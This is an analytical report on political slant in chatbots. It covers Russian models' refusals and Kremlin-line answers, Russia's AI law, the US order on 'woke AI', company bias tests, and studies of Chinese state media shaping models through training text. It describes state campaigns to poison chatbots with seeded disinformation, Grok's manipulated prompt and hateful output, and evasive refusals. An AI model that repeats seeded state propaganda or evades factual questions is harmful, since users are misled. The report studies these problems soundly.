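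YandexGPT and GigaChat often gave the same message when refusing different questions, which suggests a filter. Other refusals varied in wording and probably came from the model itself, sometimes because it lacked information about the person in question. Evasive replies also count as refusals. When Noels and colleagues asked YandexGPT in Russian about Hunter Biden, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex search.

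Omission is harder to measure because there is no agreed list of what a description of, for example, Joseph Stalin must include. Noels and colleagues therefore compared the models' descriptions with one another. Another model read each answer and noted whether it accused the person of any of a list of international crimes, or credited them with opposing one. It did the same for human rights and for the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned an accusation or credit, the study counted it as an omission when a model left it out. GPT-4o, for instance, left out a widely mentioned crime for 9% of a group of 310 people from developed countries.

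Most of the models that set this standard are Western, and Noels and colleagues warn that it may exaggerate how much the others omit. The 80% threshold partly guards against this, because when all 14 models answer, 12 must make an accusation for it to count, and the Western models can't reach that number alone. But the two Russian models still lose marks for leaving out an accusation that the other 12 all make, while the Western models lose none for leaving out an accusation against an American politician that only the five Russian and Chinese models make.

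The method can also miss censorship. If all three Chinese models answer but leave out the same fact, at most 11 models mention it, so none of the three is marked down for the omission. The consensus also covered crimes by only nine of the 57 Chinese-born people, so one person can change a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

Answer length is probably a bigger problem. The three models that stood out for omissions, Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT, also gave the shortest answers. Short answers leave things out regardless of political bias, so the omission scores are weak evidence that YandexGPT leaves out more for political reasons than GigaChat does. The refusal results don't have this problem.

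The Ghent findings seem to conflict with Samokhodskyi's, however. In the Ghent study, YandexGPT often refused to answer in Russian, whereas in Samokhodskyi's audit Alice, which runs on Yandex's models, never did. The Ghent team used an older, smaller model, YandexGPT 4 Lite, and asked about people, while Samokhodskyi asked about claims for which the Kremlin has a ready answer. Yandex may also have changed how its models respond between the two studies. In 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Alice a "terrible coward" for its evasive answers. Some newer Chinese models also refuse less and state the official position more, and similar political pressure could have had the same effect in Russia. Repeating the Ghent requests with the current Alice would help to resolve the conflict.

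### A law that came after the answers

Russia had no AI law when Samokhodskyi ran his tests, so other pressures must explain Alice's answers. In 2008, officials went to Yandex's offices to demand that its search results and headlines present the war in Georgia the way the Kremlin wanted, according to Respublica. The company must also follow Russia's general censorship rules on the war in Ukraine, people the state labels "foreign agents" and many other subjects. Two months into the 2022 invasion, a Yandex search for Bucha returned only scenic views of the suburb.

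Parliament's lower house passed the AI law on 8 July 2026, and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. It covers models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and creates two categories. A "sovereign" model must be entirely Russian, while a "national" one may include foreign components. An industry source quoted in Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) expected Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national. *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (Гончарук, 2026), an article in the government's newspaper, reported that both must comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values".

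The government still has to approve a procedure for checking a model's values, according to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) in the law firm guide *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. They also stress that the law doesn't ban foreign models. A March 2026 proposal would have restricted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the name of traditional values, according to Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (2026). Instead, from March 2027 the government may list the cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Officials mainly have state information systems in mind, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect that the list could grow.

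The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026) argues that the law puts domestic models under state control and that Moscow wants to export the same approach. On paper the law is milder than China's Measures, which bind almost every public chatbot. Russian developers apparently have to meet the values requirement only if they want a status that brings state support. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the point was to "mark" Russian AI so that the state could support it, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The difference from China's rules may not matter much for Yandex, since Alice was giving official-line answers before the law existed. The list of cases in which foreign models are restricted matters more for Yandex's users. If the government extended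 it to schools, for example, pupils there would lose the foreign models that could contradict Alice.

### Russian state sources in foreign chatbots

People outside Russia can also encounter Russian state media through chatbots other than Alice. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site tied to Russian intelligence. Riddle's 18% figure comes from this study, which counted only citations.

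The chatbots cited state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones such as "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?", and 24% of answers to requests that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. ChatGPT cited the most state sources and Gemini the fewest. Results varied little across the five languages tested, but Maristany de las Casas didn't test Russian, and Samokhodskyi found that DeepSeek's answers changed in that language.

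Readers can't always tell that a cited page comes from Russian state media. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and listed it beside verified sources.

The reason chatbots find such pages is disputed. NewsGuard blames "grooming", the practice of flooding the web with false stories so that chatbots will learn or retrieve them. Its main suspect is the Pravda network. According to Re: Russia, a site that analyses Russian politics, the network consists of about 180 sites, has very few human readers and is aimed at automated systems. Gizmodo, citing NewsGuard's research, reported that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has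 infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, reports an April 2025 test of this explanation. The researchers also considered an alternative, the data void, which is a topic with so little reliable coverage that a search turns up whatever else exists. They wrote 13 English prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers put each prompt to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers.

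Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim, and 34, or 8%, cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from the obscure ones. Prompts about well-known claims produced no Pravda links, though they should have if seeding had worked broadly. Most of the answers that cited Pravda also warned that the claim was unverified or linked to disinformation. But about a third of those that didn't support the claim presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

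The gap between 33% and 5% has several causes. The paper on the April test criticises NewsGuard for publishing neither its full prompts nor its scoring rules, and for counting some answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots. Its report came out in March 2025, which gave companies a few weeks to fix the problem before the April test, but NewsGuard's prompts still drew Pravda links that month.

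The data-void explanation fits the pattern of citations better, and it is reassuring for ordinary users, who rarely ask about obscure false stories such as the one about laboratories in Armenia. But the two explanations are less opposed than they appear in the dispute. A network that publishes millions of pages can fill gaps that nobody else covers, and can invent stories that no reliable outlet has had a reason to mention. Such seeding would produce the pattern that the researchers found. Their test counts against the stronger claim that Moscow has changed what chatbots say about the main facts of the war, but it covered retrieval much better than training, where state text can also enter a model.

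UNITED24 Media, citing Bloomberg, wrote in June 2026 that leaked documents from the Social Design Agency describe fake reference sites and imitation news outlets meant to influence AI systems. The firm works under Russia's Presidential Administration. The documents don't show that these efforts succeeded, and the researchers who tested NewsGuard's explanation point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

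### What a second chatbot adds

A Russian speaker who uses Alice could learn a good deal by adding ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Alice gave at most one good answer out of seven in Russian. The weakest American chatbot fell short on three questions across all three languages, so it gave at least four good answers out of seven in Russian. DeepSeek would also help, especially if the user can ask in Ukrainian or English, and it is easier to access in Belarus than Western chatbots are. The Ghent results also support adding a foreign chatbot, because both Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, the subject on which a Russian reader most needs another source.

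Some foreign models would be poor alternatives to Russian chatbots. *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, a study by Ukrainian data journalists, gave 27 downloadable models from several countries 2,803 questions in English and had them choose among four answers, from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. The most pro-Russian model picked disinformation in nearly a third of its answers, according to Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine*. Being forced to choose may have made some models look worse than they would in conversation.

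Access also limits what people can learn. People in Russia have few chatbots to choose from, but Alice also has many users in other countries. Yandex estimates that one in six households in Kazakhstan has a device with Alice. Yandex's search engine has about 10% of the market in Latvia, where people can also use ChatGPT.

A foreigner who also uses Alice gains much less from it. In English, its answers on who is to blame are mostly refusals, and the rest resemble Western chatbots' answers. In July 2026 its answer to the blog Russia Matters was that lawyers had described the war as an act of aggression. When the blog's staff asked who was winning, Claude and Alice both called it a stalemate and put Russia's recent gains at about 15 square miles. Alice added an estimate that Ukraine had gained roughly 19 square miles over a similar period, but the estimate came from *The Economist*, a British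 magazine.

In Russian, Alice gives an account that American chatbots don't, and some Russian scholars think those chatbots leave out too much. In *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI*, Baysha and Trofimov (2026) analysed a 958-word ChatGPT answer on the origins of the conflict. They noted that it described Russia as having "sought to keep Ukraine in its strategic orbit" and the West as having "supported" the protesters' demands, though the West had interests of its own. This criticism of the wording is fair, but one answer can't show that ChatGPT usually writes this way. Much of what they want added is far more disputed, including the claim that the change of government in 2014 was a "false flag" operation.

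Alice doesn't help a foreigner judge such claims, because it states the Kremlin's version as fact even when that version is false, as with Bucha. Baysha and Trofimov's article is a better source for understanding the Russian position, because it names its authors and cites sources that a reader can check.

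## The United States order on ideological neutrality in AI

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. "Woke" is a mostly disparaging term for progressive views on race, gender and related subjects. The United States has nothing like China's rules on what chatbots may tell the public.

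### What the order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agency heads to buy only models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and "not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

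That exception lets companies disclose the judgments instead of changing their models, for example by sharing test results or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On a broad reading, it would let a company sell the government a model with openly progressive or conservative instructions. But the same principle requires models to be neutral, and it is unclear how a model with a disclosed slant could meet that requirement. Disclosure doesn't excuse false answers, because the truth-seeking principle has no such exception.

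The order binds executive departments, the military, independent agencies and government-owned corporations. It doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. According to its opening section, the government should be cautious about regulating how privately sold models work. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

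### From the order to the contracts

On 11 December 2025, the White House budget director gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, a list of what the filters block, and any changes the company made to comply with another government's regulations. Those changes could reveal whether Chinese or European law had shaped a model.

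The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models under free open-source licences, though agencies should still check these models before using them. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", which makes it sound more even-handed, but the order still contains them.

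The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles and let the government test models with benchmarks it didn't have to disclose. The stricter June draft would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance, according to *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, a guide from the law firm Jenner & Block.

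The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is much milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. GSA dropped the ban on partisan judgments and capped the removal costs at 25% of the affected order. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. A formal rulemaking with public comments is still to come.

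The Pentagon issued its own contract templates the next day, with a reminder that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). So the order was fully in force in late 2026, but GSA's contract terms required less than the order's text does.

GSA's March draft would also have banned foreign AI systems from these contracts. The final clause still includes requirements on a model's origin and foreign control, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors don't have to pass these requirements on to suppliers of models with public code and training data, but Will notes that models with only public weights get no such exception. Many of the best-known Chinese models have only public weights. Federal agencies are therefore unlikely to buy DeepSeek for their employees, who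 can still use it at home.

### Do American models lean?

The argument for the order is that popular models have a political lean and that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for it. There is some evidence for the first claim. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models give more neutral answers, which users trusted more.

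An analysis of chatbots' answers also found a left lean, which matters because people can perceive a lean that isn't there. The Washington Post examined how leading chatbots handled about 29 sensitive issues, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never only the right-leaning view. A left-leaning answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the evidence may favour one side on some issues. But an official who asks for a summary of a policy dispute should get the main arguments on both sides, and these models often didn't provide them.

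American companies also make value choices that users may not notice. One example in the order is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. The description matches Gemini, and Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how quickly such choices can change. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July the company added an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. xAI might have satisfied the order's disclosure exception by publishing that instruction,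 even though few users read system prompts.

Google was more cautious, announcing in December 2023 that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered ahead of the 2024 votes. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined to name the sitting US president. Such a refusal is neutral in the sense that it favours no party, but it leaves the user without an answer. The Ghent study also found that Gemini refused unusually often for a Western model.

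### Who decides what is neutral

Critics object that the order lets the government in power define neutrality. Its description of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People dispute these concepts, but researchers also study them, and a model can hardly summarise research on hiring discrimination without mentioning them. A later administration could keep the order's rules and name a conservative idea as the forbidden dogma.

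The final contract clause reduces this risk but does not remove it. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". McSherry fears that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the clause a clear improvement but thinks it still leaves officials some room to pressure a vendor.

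Secret tests would make the problem worse. A company that can't see the test has to guess which answers will fail, as Chinese companies do with the Measures, and will probably be overly cautious. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA in July 2026 to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed government ones.

The order could also affect people outside the government. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) points out that the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, so companies have a reason to consider its wishes when deciding what their models may say. The effect on other customers depends on how companies comply. Adding instructions only to the government's version would leave other customers' versions unchanged, and Hall's results suggest that such instructions could be enough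 to make many models more neutral. Retraining the model's weights would change it for everyone. The order's wording covers how a model is developed, which suggests retraining, but Vought's guidance also recognises customisable instructions as a control.

The government's harshest known use of its purchasing power against an AI company was Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. It followed a dispute with the Pentagon, which reportedly wanted to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). 商傳媒 reports that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company and that the Pentagon listed it as a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said it was no longer a security threat. The dispute was about permitted uses, and nobody invoked the neutrality order to justify the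 ban, but other vendors could see that they might lose federal business if they quarreled with the administration.

Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, makes nearly the opposite criticism and argues that Vought's guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. If that is right, the order may do little about the political lean of AI models while making companies nervous.

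### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), released on 9 October, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic framed from five political perspectives. Another language model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's charged language, expressing personal political opinions, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

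GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than the earlier models GPT-4o and o3, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real replies showed political bias, a figure that is low partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for things other than politics.

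Anthropic's November test uses pairs of opposite requests. One pair asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens it (eWeek's *Anthropic*). A grading model checks whether both answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Two Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*.

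The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on the choice of grader.

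The Washington Post tested a later Claude model than Anthropic did and measured something different, which may explain why its analysis seems to conflict with Claude's high scores on Anthropic's test. Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps both sides equally when asked to argue for them, while the Post examined which views a model offers on a sensitive issue. Most users probably don't ask for essays on both sides, and a model that writes two equally good ones on abortion could still give only one side's arguments to someone who simply asks about the subject.

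Neither company's score measures whether a model's answers are true. A model that argues equally well for a true claim and a false one could get a perfect score for even-handedness, but it would fail the order's first principle if it presented the false claim as fact. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

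If every American company trained its models to pass similar tests, each chatbot would present more views, a gain in internal pluralism. But the chatbots might become more alike, so someone who compared ChatGPT with Claude would learn less from the second answer.

### Compared with a licensing regime

China's Measures, with their checks before release, are close to a licensing system.

| | US order | China's Measures |
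|---|---|---|
| Scope | models that federal agencies buy | almost all chatbots for the mainland public |
| Sanction | loss of the contract and some removal costs | fines or closure of the service |
| Can critics publish? | yes, and GSA changed its clause after their comments | only within the limits of state censorship |
| Are rival models legal? | yes, outside the government's own purchases | only if they comply with the content rules and complete the filing |

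The last row matters most for ordinary users. An American who distrusts the order's idea of neutrality can use any chatbot that ignores it, including a Chinese one, while people in China have few legal alternatives to models that follow the Measures. The American system depends more on companies' commercial decisions. A firm that sells nothing to the government can disregard the order, but the largest developers want federal contracts, and most Americans use their chatbots.

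### Has the order changed what public models say?

There is no good evidence yet that the order has changed AI models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can't show an effect, because both companies began working on political bias before the order. Anthropic has reported bias results for each of its models since February 2025, and eWeek dates its training for even-handedness to early 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to explain much of the model's 30% improvement on political bias. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its results to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Political pressure may well have encouraged both companies to publicise their results, but that doesn't show that it changed their models.

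The Washington Post's results suggest that the lean persisted in leading models a year after the order. They don't show whether it had shrunk, which would require testing models from before July 2025 with the same questions and scoring. To tell whether the order had caused any change, researchers would also need to compare companies that sell to the US government with developers that don't. If only the government's suppliers had moved towards the centre, the order would be a plausible cause, though those companies might also have been trying to win over conservative customers.

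## Chinese state media in the training data of American models

American companies don't have to follow China's content rules, but they train their models on text from across the web, including sites that the Chinese government controls or censors. Waight and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, argue that this control already affects what ChatGPT and Claude tell people. They base this on six linked studies. They concede that each study, taken alone, could have a more innocent explanation, so the studies' controls matter as much as their main results.

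### Official wording in the training text

The first study looked for government wording in CulturaX, a public collection of training text taken from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use. Waight and colleagues compared CulturaX's Chinese documents, which number about 189 million, with two sets of news articles that they call state-coordinated media. One set contains about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and the other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

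Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. To check the cut-off, two research assistants read pairs that only just passed it. One thought 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other thought 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. The control documents, which were about soccer and the weather, matched at about the overall rate, so stock phrases common to all Chinese writing can't fully explain the high political figures.

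Waight and colleagues also report that the matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair, because the matching documents can come from anywhere on the web and need only contain some official wording, while the Wikipedia pages come from a single site. When they searched in the same way for text copied from Wikipedia, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

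Most of the matching documents contain official passages among other material, and only 12% come from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked every state news site would therefore still collect most of this text.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested their models. The team chose 1,000 20-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. Three OpenAI models and two Claude models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

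A model might complete a cliché correctly without ever having seen it. To check for this, Waight and colleagues repeated the test with common phrases from other Chinese web text. The models completed these no more often than the official phrases, even though the next word was harder to guess in the official ones. The models had very probably seen the official phrases in training, but nobody can tell where, because a foreign newspaper that quotes a party communiqué to criticise it contains the same words.

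### Retraining a model on scripted news

A model can memorise a phrase without adopting the view behind it. The third study therefore took Llama 2, an older Meta model that had seen hardly any Chinese text, and continued its pre-training on Chinese documents of three kinds:

- news that the government had scripted
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from similar dates
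- random web documents from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated ones

Every version then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training.

After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to Beijing almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Unscripted news and random Chinese web documents also moved the answers in Beijing's favour, but by less. Chinese text in general can't explain the whole effect of scripted news, since the web documents had a smaller effect, and neither can the choice of topics, since unscripted news also had a smaller effect.

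After training on 64,000 documents, the team asked each version whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on web documents answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

The effect was strongest when the prompts were in Chinese. It also carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese. English answers shifted too, so even readers who never use Chinese are somewhat affected.

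Of the six studies, only this one changed the training text and observed the result, so it is the best evidence of cause and effect. But the set-up probably exaggerates the effect. Llama was trained on the official articles last, and recent training text tends to influence models more. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are scattered among trillions of other words, and the developer then does much more elaborate post-training.

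### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT, so the fourth study looked for indirect signs of the same influence. A model draws more heavily on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese. If much of that text comes from the state, the model should show a prompt-language effect, describing China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects in both languages. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. The team had translated one answer in each pair, so the assistants read both in the same language and didn't know which one came from the Chinese prompt. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For the other subjects the figure was 52.8%, about what chance would produce, so GPT-3.5 wasn't more positive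 about everything in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues then ran a larger test with 828 prompts about six countries, using language models as judges. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was judged more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, the more capable model had the bigger gap. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from official Chinese coverage of friendly governments.

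One weakness is that Claude Opus judged the Claude models and GPT-4o judged the GPT models. The team had people label a sample of the answers and used the labels to correct for the judges' errors. The correction barely changed the results.

The researchers' own prompts often asked blunt questions, such as whether a given leader is a dictator. The fifth study therefore used 822 questions from real people in WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All 952 questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the effect doesn't depend on the researchers' wording.

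The same conversations give a rough idea of how often this matters. Waight and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, the user asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work. In about 30%, or roughly one in 200 of all the Chinese-language conversations, the user wanted information or an opinion. A student in China who needs a politics essay may well want the official phrases, but someone who asks ChatGPT to assess a former premier probably doesn't.

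### Thirty-seven other countries

If state media cause the language gap for China, other countries with controlled media should show a similar gap. The sixth study tested 37 countries, from Norway to Turkmenistan. It included only countries where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live, so each country's own media probably supply much of the training text in its language. This rule excludes widely shared languages such as Arabic and Spanish.

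Waight and colleagues put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's media, the more the models favoured its government when answering in its language. For countries with the freest media, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

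A model might just be more polite in Turkmen or Uzbek than in English. To rule this out, the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern disappeared. English might also be an odd point of comparison, so they tried Spanish and Chinese instead. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the comparison language.

The result is still a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways, including how much their citizens write online and what they can safely say there. Self-censorship by ordinary people would produce much the same gap as state newspapers, though one could reasonably call that state influence too.

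A smaller test on vaccination schedules suggested that public health institutions can also shape a model's answers in their country's language. A model can apparently pick up the views of any institution that publishes a lot of consistent text in a language with few other sources. This is sometimes useful, since a parent in Estonia presumably wants the Estonian schedule.

### Tests on newer models

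The commercial models in the paper date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with models current in spring 2026 and published the results on the project's website. *Memorization Evidence* lists ten newer models given the phrase-completion test, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit* compares Chinese and English answers using a panel of six judge models from five companies, so Claude no longer grades only Claude's answers.

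The gap between the languages remains, and newer models tend to be even more favourable to China in Chinese than older ones were.

Ozerov's October 2026 test for Vals AI covered still newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and Ozerov says that it corroborates the *Nature* paper. The test does corroborate the language gap, but it doesn't confirm the cause, because the gap could also arise if models adapt their answers to the user's likely location, as Ozerov suspects. To support this suspicion, Ozerov cites research by Chen and colleagues, who found that models internally represent a user's traits, such as education level, and that altering this representation changes the answers.

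The two explanations overlap. A model that adapts its answer to a reader in mainland China must have learned what such readers are used to hearing, most likely from mainland Chinese text. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Developers need better text if the model simply repeats its training text, but if it adapts to an imagined reader, they could train it to give everyone the same facts.

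### Two ways of writing the same Chinese sentence

Chinese and English differ in much more than politics, and a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. To avoid this problem, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt's 2025 paper, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, compared prompts in mainland China's simplified characters with the same sentences in traditional ones. The grammar and meaning are identical, but a model receives different symbols.

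Waight and colleagues mostly measured text that the state adds to the web, while Ahmed and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when a model learns from text that censors have already cut. They found that Common Crawl contained pages from 325 of 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules.

The team asked seven American models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and repeated each prompt ten times. As a control, they used 491 harmless nouns. Their main tool was a classifier, a small model they trained to tell articles in Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91% of a set of news articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

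In one pair of answers about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT mentioned farming, music, festivals and "some tense relations" with Han people when it wrote in simplified characters, but described surveillance, mass detention and international condemnation when it wrote in traditional characters.

Across all the prompts, the results were more mixed. GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2 gave answers that resembled censored text more often in simplified characters than in traditional ones. But Llama showed the same difference for the harmless nouns, so censorship may not explain its result. The two Claude models showed the reverse pattern, with the classifier labelling a substantial share of their traditional answers as censored but almost none of their simplified ones.

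Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless report evidence of censorship bias in every model. That conclusion is too strong, because they count any significant difference in refusals as evidence, regardless of which script drew more. Most of the models refused more often in traditional characters. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was prompted in Chinese, only two of the four measures showed a difference, and both also showed one for the harmless nouns.

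The remaining evidence is fairly good for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models. It supports Waight and colleagues' argument, because translation can't explain a difference between two scripts of the same language. But it doesn't rule out Ozerov's explanation, since simplified characters are also a clue to where the user lives.

### Does the slant come from post-training instead?

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which appeared in the same month as the *Nature* study, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with the post-trained versions that the same developers released. If a national slant comes from the web text, the base model should already have it.

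The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two unnamed countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries, with each country taking both roles, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually named different countries in answer to the two questions, as a model should if it prefers one side.

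The models had to choose between A and B, and Bladon and Bent read off the probability of each letter. They report the results as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P(China's letter) / P(the other country's letter))

The scores are averages for English prompts. Zero means even odds between China and the other country, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Negative scores favour the other country.

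| Model family | Developer's country | Base model | After post-training | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
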